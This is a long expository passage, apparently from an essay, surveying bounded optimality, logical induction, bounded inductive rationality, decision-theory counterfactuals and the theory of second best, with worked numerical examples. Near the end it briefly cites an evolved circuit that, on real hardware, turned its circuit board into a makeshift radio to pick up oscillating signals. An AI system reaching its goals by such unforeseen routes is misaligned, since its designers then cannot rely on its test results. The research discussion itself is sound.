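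The designer is in a better position than the agent, because a program designed once can be used for many decisions. In restricted problems, the designer can also find the best program quickly. With 40 networks, Russell and Subramanian's results leave about 1.1 trillion sequences to consider. Their method builds the best sequence from shorter ones. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the networks' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of networks, which here is about 1.3 million.

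The networks also don't have to be perfect. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimates of the procedures' quality are wrong by at most d, the resulting program is within ε + 2d of the best. With ε at 0.02 and d at 0.01, the program is at most 0.04 worse than the best. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there is a much wider range of programs to choose from.

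Which program is best also depends heavily on the environments in E. If E contains only a single chess game against an opponent whose replies are known and fixed, the best program can play a stored list of winning moves without reasoning. Bounded optimality requires a program to reason only if its environments vary more than it can prepare for.

### Charging for computation

Another approach is to let the agent use any program, without fixing a machine, and subtract a penalty for computation from its utility. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) illustrates this with a quiz. A contestant sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Without a computer, most people should pass unless the number is easy to check.

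For any particular number, though, the winning program that takes the least computation is trivial. It just prints the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime", and stops. The contestant's difficulty is knowing which of these two programs to use. Halpern and colleagues therefore take into account the contestant's uncertainty about how accurate each program is and how long it will take. A quick test that is usually right can then be better than a slow one that is always right.

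When an agent's computation is limited, information can be valuable even if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about what it wants to know. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the secret, so by the usual definition it has no value. But it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

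When each piece of evidence takes effort to consider, first impressions can also matter more. Suppose two people read the same reports about a trial in the same order. The early reports suggest innocence, and the later ones suggest guilt more strongly. A reader who already leaned towards innocence may soon be confident enough to stop, while the other keeps reading and concludes that the defendant is guilty. They reach opposite beliefs even though each stopped when further reading no longer seemed worth the effort.

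This explanation is convincing only if we can independently measure the penalty for thinking. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, however strange, someone can invent an objective that the policy maximizes. If psychologists can freely adjust that penalty, they can make almost any mistake look optimal.

### Limiting memory

Other researchers treat the agent as a finite automaton and limit how many states it has, instead of penalizing it for computation. Abraham Neyman used this limit in 1985 to study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players without this limit know how many rounds there will be, they defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no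 reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's theorem as, in essence, a result about bounded optimality. Under the theorem, the players can sustain an essentially cooperative equilibrium if the number of states in each automaton is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For example, to cooperate with a cooperative partner for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, an automaton has to count the rounds, which takes at least 100 states. If both players' automata have only 50 states, neither can carry out this plan, so neither player has to guard against it. This is another case in which players with less computing power can do better because of how others respond to them.

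Andrea Wilson applied the same limit to a single decision. An agent receives a long series of signals about whether the world is in a good or a bad state, and eventually has to act. An unlimited agent would count every signal. Wilson showed that the best automaton with a given number of states responds only to the strongest signal for each side. Its states form a line from "good" to "bad", and each strong signal may move it one step. Once it reaches either end, it is very unlikely to move back.

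Halpern and colleagues describe two such automata with five states, numbered from 0 for "good" to 4 for "bad". The world is bad, but the early signals suggest that it is good. The automaton that starts in state 1 moves to state 0 and gets stuck there. The one that starts in state 2 moves only to state 1, then goes to state 4 when the signals change. They reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, even though each has the design that performs best for its memory, averaged over all the evidence it might have received.

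Halpern and colleagues then consider a world that can change. In one simulation, it switches between a good and a bad state with probability 0.001 per round. A risky action earns 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, while a safe action earns nothing. The agent receives signals only when it takes the risky action. An agent that always knew the current state would average 0.5 per round, and one that chose at random would average zero. A simple automaton with five internal states earned more than 0.4 per round, and one with two earned more than 0.15.

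Halpern and colleagues proved that their simple design gets as close as one likes to the ideal 0.5 if it has enough states and the world changes slowly enough. They couldn't work out the best automaton for each number of states. An agent can therefore come close to a limit that applies to every design, even when nobody knows which design is best.

### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that starts with a default, Q, which is how likely it would be to choose each option without further thought. Thinking lets it replace these probabilities with better ones, P, but it pays for the change. It maximizes

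the expected utility of P − (1/α) × the sum, over every option x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum is zero if P equals Q and grows as P moves away from Q. The number α measures how easily the agent can think. If α is close to 0, the agent sticks to its default, and as α grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and by default the agent picks each with equal probability. If α is 2, its best policy is to pick the better option 88% of the time, for a score of 0.72 after the penalty. Always picking the better option would score only 0.65. Unlike an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, this agent gains by randomizing, because going from 88% to 100% would raise the penalty by more than it raised the expected utility.

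An agent can reach these probabilities without evaluating every option. It draws an option at random from Q and, if the highest possible utility is 1, accepts it with probability e^(α(U − 1)), where U is the option's utility. If it rejects the option, it draws another. With α at 10, it always accepts an option worth 1, accepts one worth 0.9 about 37% of the time, and hardly ever accepts one worth 0.5. This is a form of satisficing, because the agent takes the first option that meets its standard, but the standard varies at random from draw to draw.

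Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. A random choice has an average utility of about 0.33. With α at 10, the agent should examine about 19 options on average, for a utility of 0.89. With α at 100, it should examine about 199, for a utility of 0.99. As with the earlier random search for a good enough policy, the number of options makes almost no difference as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same.

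The formula measures only how far the agent departs from its default. If a difficult proof and a glance at a label justify the same change in P, the penalty is the same for both. Russell and Subramanian's definition would distinguish them, because it counts the time each takes on a particular machine.

### How people plan

Resource-rational analysis uses this kind of theory to study human thought. A researcher works out the best way to use limited mental resources on a task, then checks whether people think that way. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues did this for planning in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022). They tracked people's mouse movements in a task where rewards on possible routes stayed hidden until the planner clicked on them. The clicks showed which possibilities people considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

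In the model of Callaway and colleagues, planning is a series of mental operations that build a decision tree. The best strategy maximizes the expected utility of the finished plan minus a penalty for each operation. As a simpler, invented example, suppose a planner must take one of three routes, each hiding a reward that is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The planner can click on a route to reveal its reward, but each click subtracts 1 from the total.

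| Strategy | Average reward | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never click | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click on all three routes | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop at the first +10, and after two clicks at most | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The last strategy is best. Once the planner has found a +10, no other route can be better. After two −10s, the planner will take the third route whatever it hides, so a third click can't change the decision.

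Callaway and colleagues found that people adapted their planning to the environment. People's behaviour broadly matched the optimal model and didn't match any single simpler rule, such as always exploring the most promising route first. It also differed systematically from the optimal model, and Callaway and colleagues suggest that mental limits the model leaves out may explain the differences. An earlier conference paper, *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018), reported two experiments with similar results. In the first, the resource-rational model predicted the steps of people's planning better than previous models.

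These results don't imply that people calculate the best way to plan. The researchers did that calculation, which can be harder than the planning task itself. People could have acquired good habits through evolution or practice, just as a designer can give a mail sorter a good sequence of networks. But the suggestion about missing mental limits has the same weakness as adjustable penalties, because one could explain any difference from the model by adding another limit. A new limit is worth adding only if it predicts something researchers can test separately.

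### Work that pays off later

An agent can also spend computation now to reduce the computation its later decisions need. A chess engine, for example, might build a table of endgame results once and then consult it in thousands of games. AIXI ignores its own computation, so it has no reason to save a result for later. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a theory of "work-bounded agents", for which saving results matters. Such an agent has a fixed system for running programs, and a memory that can hold programs, data and unfinished calculations.

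Sunehag compares complete plans that perform well enough on a series of future tasks. The comparison favors plans that need less information, less work to build useful resources, less work to maintain them and do the tasks, and less storage for those resources. The work of deciding what to build also counts, so the agent's deliberation is part of what is scored, as in bounded optimality.

Suppose a table takes 1,000 units of work to build and 2 per task to maintain, and saves 12 units each time the agent uses it. If the agent uses it on every task, the work saved equals the work spent after 100 tasks. If the agent uses it less and less often, for instance only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the upkeep eventually exceeds the total saving. Combining the four quantities into a single total also requires choosing how much a unit of storage counts relative to a unit of work, and different weights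 can favour different plans.

Sunehag also describes a search for useful routines that always finishes. It tests every routine up to a certain length on a fixed set of training tasks. Some routines might run forever, so the agent alternates between running each one and running a slow method that is certain to succeed, and uses the first correct answer. The agent then keeps the routine with the lowest total work, including switching and checking. The slow method by itself is one of the candidates, so the chosen routine can't need more work than that on the training tasks. It might not help on other tasks, and the search can require a lot of computation. With a limit of 30 bits, there are about two billion routines to test.

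## How should an agent choose before it has finished the calculation?

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. Option A pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, and option B pays 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, then take A if it is 1 and B if it is 0, but the computation is almost certainly far too long for anyone to finish. If the agent can't predict the digit any better than a coin toss, A seems to be worth 0.5 to it, so it should take B.

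Ordinary probability theory rules out this reasoning, even though it looks obvious. The definition of pi determines the digit, so the probability that it is 1 must be 0 or 1. An agent that weighs the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses has the same problem, because it needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done.

### Why probability theory assumes that the agent knows all of logic

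*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) separates two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might still be unsure of its output. They may not know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and more observation would remove that uncertainty. Or they may not have worked out what the program does, for example because it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and more thinking removes it.

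Probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty, because a basic law says that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. So an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

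The standard defence of the laws of probability has the same flaw. Bruno de Finetti argued that a bookmaker can sell a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money, to anyone who breaks these laws. But the bookmaker can do this just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the agent pays 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 when the digit in option A is 1, a bookmaker who has computed that the digit is 0 is certain to keep the 50 cents.

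Ian Hacking tried to relax the theory in 1967. His paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking, 2012) considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring people to be certain of a logical truth only if they know it is one.

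With this change, an agent that hasn't computed the digit may give it a probability of 0.5. But it may also assign 0.99 and so take option A. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the laws until someone finds a proof doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

### Prices for mathematical claims

Their own solution, logical induction, treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. It has three parts:

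- A deductive process publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The agent sets a price for each mathematical statement every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 50 cents, the agent must buy or sell shares at 50 cents.
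- Traders are programs that respond to the prices by buying and selling. They have to be efficient, which means that the time a trader takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

We value a trader's holdings under every way of calling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

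Suppose an agent always charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10. The trader risks at most the $4.50 it has spent by day 9. From day 10 onwards, all its shares are worth $1 and it gains another 50 cents every day, so the agent isn't a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "P or Q" is a theorem, but neither P nor Q is. A trader that buys ten shares in P at 20 cents each and ten in Q at 30 cents each spends $5. Once the process publishes "P or Q", the shares are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two statements must be true.

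The standard is achievable because the traders have limited computing time. A trader with unlimited time could compute any digit of pi before betting on it, and an agent could protect itself only by knowing the digits too.

Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trade to change gradually as prices change, which deals with paradoxes. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Without this restriction, traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, making money whatever the price was. With it, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random.

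### How an agent can set such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. Their program lists all the efficient traders and combines them into a single firm, starting with the first few and adding more each day. The program limits how much each trader can lose and gives smaller stakes to traders further down the list.

On day n, the program tries one set of prices after another until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements are true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the firm could too, because it has a fixed stake in that trader and can lose at most $2 on all the others combined. So no efficient trader can exploit them.

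### What follows for claims without a proof

Each price must eventually settle, because if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The final prices obey the laws of probability, and theorems end up at $1. They are limit computable, so the agent gets closer and closer to them but can't in general tell how close it is.

A much simpler program could also get the theorems right eventually, by giving every statement a probability of 0 until it found a proof. A logical inductor has the advantage that it can recognise patterns long before it finds proofs. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input, the only way to prove it is to run the program. The statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, even if running the program would take a billion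 days.

If the price of such statements kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and start again. It would never risk more than $1. So the price of the statement about input n must approach $1 by day n, however long the proof takes.

The agent does not become certain of the general claim that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, because a statement without a proof ends up with a price below $1 even if it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable, because a program's probabilities can't both converge to ones that obey the laws of probability and approach certainty for every general claim whose individual cases are all true.

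When there is no pattern to find, the agent learns the right frequency. If no efficient method can predict distant decimal digits of pi, the probability the agent gives to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. For binary digits, the probability it gives to a 1 approaches 50%. An agent that gives the digit in option A a 50% chance of being 1 would value A at 0.5 and take B, which is the common-sense choice.

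But logical induction's guarantees cover only the long run, so the agent may not have learned this by the time it has to choose. An agent could charge 99 cents for a share in the 10¹⁰⁰th digit for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices were sound, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor.

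The program is also extremely slow because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by brute-force search. A stricter limit on the traders' computing time would make it faster, but it would miss more patterns. It has no way to prioritize questions, so it can't focus on the one digit that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the way the method updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

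### Learning which advice to trust

An agent could try to use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails, for a reason Garrabrant identified in 2017. The agent has to judge what would happen if it took options it doesn't take. If it never takes an option, bets on what would follow are never settled, so a mistaken probability can last forever. The agent could avoid this by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

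Their alternative is bounded inductive rationality, which applies to an agent that makes a long series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards of the options the agent didn't choose.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that give advice. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. To test a hypothesis, the agent takes the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is

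the sum, over all its tests, of (reward received − reward promised)

A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit.

Suppose option B gives a reward of 0.6 in every round, and option A gives a reward equal to a different distant binary digit of pi each time. The table shows how three hypotheses would do if the digits are unpredictable.

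| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Take A | 0.9 | 0.5 | about −40 |
| Take A | 0.49 | 0.5 | about +1 |

The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises 0.9, as long as it tests that hypothesis now and then. It can't keep rejecting the one that recommends B, because B always yields at least the 0.6 that hypothesis promises. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.6. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 per round on average, which it can do only by taking B in nearly every round.

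If B yielded only 0.4, the hypothesis that promises 0.49 for A would force the agent to raise its estimate to at least 0.49, and similar hypotheses promising closer to 0.5 would raise it further. The agent would then have to take A nearly every time.

Neither condition is enough by itself. An agent could avoid overestimating by always taking A and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. If an agent always gave an estimate of 1, no hypothesis would ever promise more, so the agent could choose anything.

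### An offer that depends on the agent's own choice

Oesterheld and colleagues also apply their theory to a problem that an omniscient agent can't solve. The agent chooses between a safe option, which pays 0.5, and another option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem and 0 otherwise.

An agent that knew everything would know its own choice. If it was going to take the safe option, the other option would be worth 1, which is more than the safe one. If it was going to take the other option, that option would be worth 0, which is less than the safe one. Either way, it would knowingly make the worse choice, so an agent that doesn't randomize can't satisfy the standard theory.

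A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and always correctly predicts a reward of 0.5, so the agent's average reward must be at least 0.5. The other option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can reach that average only by learning to take the safe option nearly every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an agent that always misses a better option can still earn more than one that minimizes regret. Regret, a common measure in research on repeated choices, is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In their example, p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75, with a regret of 0.25 because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always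 takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

### An auction for advice

To show that a program can meet both conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

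Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually accumulate enough to be tested again. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances must cover any overestimates, so after 1,000 rounds the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

The agent may still take a very long time to find good advice. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends an option that always gives a reward of 0.5, and the tenth recommends one that always gives 0.6. If no other hypothesis bids more than 0.5, the tenth can't win until its allowances add up to 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce this to about 660 rounds, but the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds would rise to about 0.10.

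The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never test the promise.

### Why a single decision is harder

This theory doesn't strictly settle the original choice between a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and a guaranteed 0.6. Both conditions concern only the long run, so an agent that faces this choice only once can take option A without breaking either.

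Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could do better. They write that it is naive to hope for a theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or of what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. They don't prove this, but there is good reason to believe at least part of it. For any single digit, the best program prints the right answer immediately, as in the quiz about prime numbers. If we judge programs only by their results on that digit, a lucky guess beats careful reasoning. Over thousands of unpredictable digits, guesses are right only half the time, so results are a fairer test.

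Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality defines the best program for a machine even if the machine makes only one decision. But it is not a counterexample, because it requires a probability for each environment, and here the environments differ only in a digit of pi. A designer who obeys the ordinary laws of probability has to give the true digit a probability of 1, so the best program is again the one that prints it. Bounded optimality can recommend option B only if someone first supplies a different probability for the digit.

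### If a program had returned something else

An agent using UDT relies on its mathematical intuition to assign probabilities to facts it hasn't worked out, such as how accurate Omega's prediction program is. A logical inductor can supply these probabilities, at least in the long run. But the agent also needs to know what would happen if its program returned an output that it doesn't actually return.

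The obvious way for an agent to evaluate an option is to condition its probabilities on choosing that option, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give two reasons why this can fail. If the agent is certain it won't choose an option, that choice has probability 0, and conditioning on it is undefined. If the agent is only almost certain, the results can mislead it. Suppose it would take the best option only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. If it conditions on taking that option, it concludes that it is probably damaged and needs an expensive reset, so the best option looks bad.

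Another method is to search for proofs. The search starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome. Suppose a blackmailer can predict the agent perfectly, and will release a costly virus only if the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. Only a policy of refusing provably leads to losing nothing, so the search returns "refuse". No real program could always carry out this search, because it would have to know when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not provide a practical algorithm.

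More seriously, the search can return the wrong policy. Suppose a program's options are High, Medium and Low, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that it doesn't return Medium. Since anything follows from a falsehood, arithmetic also proves that if the program returns Medium, the reward is 3. The search may therefore recommend Medium, even though High is better.

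This can't happen if the program being examined is the search itself. If the search found a proof that it would not return some policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would return it. Returning it would contradict the proof, so if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But this helps only an agent that chooses by this search, and only when it can prove what its policies lead to.

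Soares and Fallenstein also consider drawing a diagram of everything that depends on the agent's program, then changing the program's output and tracing the effects. To draw it, someone would have to recognise copies of the program written in other programming languages, and decide how to represent an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. They found no satisfactory version of this method or the other two, and weren't sure that one exists.

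They hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help. Logical induction appeared two years later, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether their method handles such questions. People can often answer them. A mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist, not that everything would be true. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues still knew of no formal account of the conditional probabilities that an agent needs when others predict its choices.

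Bounded inductive rationality avoids the question by having the agent learn only from the rewards it receives. This works well in Newcomb's problem, because a hypothesis that recommends taking only the opaque box and predicts a reward of $1 million is right whenever the agent tests it.

In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent can't settle on the policy that UDT recommends. Suppose it plays many times and always pays when the coin lands heads. A hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises that the agent will keep its $100 would pass every test, so the agent's estimate on heads must rise to at least $100, but it gets nothing there because it pays. Its estimates on tails can't be low enough to offset this, because they must rise to the $10,100 that it receives there. The agent therefore overestimates on average, which violates the first condition.

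## Is a definition that no agent can carry out worth having?

Anyone who faults an agent for refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging needs a standard by which paying is the right policy. UDT provides one, although no agent could carry out the theory in full.

### Why define something nobody can compute?

A definition of optimality lets people compare procedures. Nau could not have found that deeper searches led to worse choices without using backward induction to determine which choices were correct. The definition can be useful even when nobody has computed the best option. For example, the truncation bound can guarantee that an agent loses at most 0.01 compared with the best plan, without identifying that plan.

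Soares and Fallenstein go further, arguing that people who can't formally state what it means to find the best decision are probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it. They are worried about AI systems that face situations their programmers never imagined, where good test results offer little assurance. Their example is a program that evolved circuit designs. In a simulation it would have evolved an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. This is a good example of a surprise, but it doesn't quite support their point, because the designers could define an oscillating signal and the circuit produced one.

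Some AI safety researchers use unbounded analysis, which means asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real machine. They often illustrate it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that a person was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position doesn't determine the opponent's next move the way each step in arithmetic determines the next. Claude Shannon's search tree deals with this by including every move the opponent could make.

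Shannon's paper appeared in 1950, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. In between, programmers needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning. So a definition can leave most of the work undone. But Poe was worse off than Shannon, because he didn't know what a chess machine should calculate, so faster machinery would not have helped him.

Supporters of unbounded analysis are right that an unlimited computer could run any program that works on a real one. They conclude that if nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. But people can do something well without being able to define what would be best. They played good chess for centuries before anyone described backward induction.

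### Definitions with a blank in them

The same researchers warn against theories that rely on a symbol nobody has defined, such as the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. They imagine a programmer implementing such a theory, who writes the code to display the board and read the players' moves, and uses random numbers for goodness in the meantime. The programmer discovers that nobody has explained how to calculate goodness only after everything else works. The programmer could have found this gap sooner by sketching the program for a computer with unlimited power and checking whether any part was blank.

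An analysis that assumes unlimited computing power can also leave out whatever made the problem hard. Suppose we want to know how an agent could justifiably trust a successor it is about to build. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly. But this requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so it doesn't address the difficult question of how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

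A definition can also leave the difficulty in a term it doesn't say how to calculate. For example, one could define an agent that adds up the effects of its actions on the world, plus "the expected utility of any damage to its own hardware", and never explain how to calculate the second part. UDT's mathematical intuition, M, is an unspecified term of this kind. AIXI has no such term once someone has chosen its weights, which is why Leike and Hutter could show exactly where the original version goes wrong.

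The case for unbounded analysis therefore supports definitions that an unlimited computer could carry out, but not ideals that have been named but not defined. It doesn't obviously cover definitions that no program can carry out, such as AIXI, though these can still be exact enough to criticize. Leike and Hutter's criterion is limit computability. The proof search that Soares and Fallenstein describe would meet it, because a program can assume that each proof doesn't exist and change its answer if it finds one.

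### Is the ideal a good place to start?

A definition could be a good standard for decisions but a poor guide to designing an agent. Russell and Subramanian suspect that the simple designs that would eventually find the right action, given enough time, may not be good starting points for programs that run on limited machines. They call this belief unproven. They also mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's PhD admissions procedure as an example of a decision procedure. They agree with his conclusion that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

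The evidence from games is mixed. Alpha-beta pruning derives directly from backward induction and returns the same answer with far less computation. The binary rule for Nim looks nothing like backward induction, and someone who only tried to speed up a full search might never have found it.

*Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (Brown, 2012) draws on about 50 years of helping people and organizations make real choices. Brown accepts that an ideal choice would obey the norms of decision theory. But he found that building a model that also obeys them is usually not the best way to get close to that choice, because a model captures only some of what a person knows and cares about. In 1961, for example, he advised a tool company executive to put a regional headquarters in southern Germany, based on the economic criteria the executive had given him. The executive chose Geneva instead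 because it had an international school for his children.

Brown also modelled his own decision about whether to have a hip replaced immediately or wait about ten years. He estimated a 40% chance that he would need a second operation if he had the surgery immediately, and assigned a utility of 50 to that outcome and 90 to avoiding it. The expected utility was 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, compared with 60 for waiting, so he had the surgery. He had been confident that he would avoid jolting the new hip, but two months later he dislodged it in a high-impact aerobics class. He still limped twenty years later.

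These are one practitioner's recollections, and a bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Still, they give some reason to doubt that imitating the ideal calculation is a good procedure. The definition doesn't need to change because of them, since Brown himself judges each method against the ideal choice.

### When meeting more of the conditions makes things worse

The general theory of second best, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, also gives a mathematical reason not to copy an ideal piece by piece. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust, 2024) introduces it with an ideal party that has 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake. If nobody comes, the host shouldn't make 100 pieces anyway. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that even keeping the ideal ratios, such as one piece per guest, can be a mistake, though it seems much safer.

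Their theorem was about economies. When an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's recollection of his own example, which has three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price equals the cost of making one more unit. Lancaster found that the regulated monopoly should generally charge more than that cost.

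For example, suppose 12 workers can each make one unit of any one of three goods, at a cost of $1 per unit, and the value of the output is the product of the three amounts. Buyers who want to maximize this value spend the same amount on each good, and all profits go back to them. If every price is $1, the economy makes four units of each good, for a value of 64. Now suppose the first good's price is stuck at $2, the third good's price is still $1, and the government can set only the second good's price.

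| Price of second good | Units of each good | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2.4, 4.8 and 4.8 | 55.3 |
| $1.33 | 2.7, 4 and 5.3 | 56.9 |
| $2.00 | 3, 3 and 6 | 54.0 |

The best price is $1.33, a third above cost. At $1, production of the second good draws too many workers away from the first, which people already buy too little of. So a government would make things worse by insisting on the ideal condition wherever it could.

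Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, stresses that only some kinds of constraint cause this trouble. If the economy had simply lost three workers, the best plan would be three units of each good, with every price still at $1. The trouble starts when a constraint blocks one of the ideal ratios and the quantities can't be chosen independently. Wiens also argues that the theorem applies to moral principles as well as policies. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it may do better to abandon the ideal balance between freedom and security too.

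Nau's results for Pearl's game are similar. A program that searched more of the tree, but still couldn't reach the end, imitated backward induction more closely and chose worse moves. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these results, because it requires quantities that vary continuously.

Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about ratios, so the best achievable state can still share some features with the ideal. In the example, the best available plan makes exactly four units of the second good, as the ideal plan does. Schwarz also suggests that the best achievable state may be the one closest to the ideal if we describe states by things that are good in themselves, contribute separately to the total and are always better in larger amounts. This is plausible, but if "closest" means the smallest total shortfall in value,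 it is true by definition and does not help an agent choose.

None of this is a reason to do without an exact definition. The table ranks the three prices by the same measure of value that defined the ideal, and without that measure nobody could show that $1.33 is best. *Assessing Ideal Theories* similarly concludes that ideals can still be suitable targets for reform, though the theorem affects how theorists should specify them. The theorem undermines the procedure of satisfying as many of the ideal's conditions as possible.

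### Coming closer to coherent belief

Getting closer to an ideal can still help if one measures closeness in the right way. Julia Staffel has argued this for degrees of belief, which are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), she describes the objection that people can't follow these laws and so aren't bound by them. The standard theory makes the problem worse because it only separates coherent beliefs from incoherent ones, and everyone's are incoherent.

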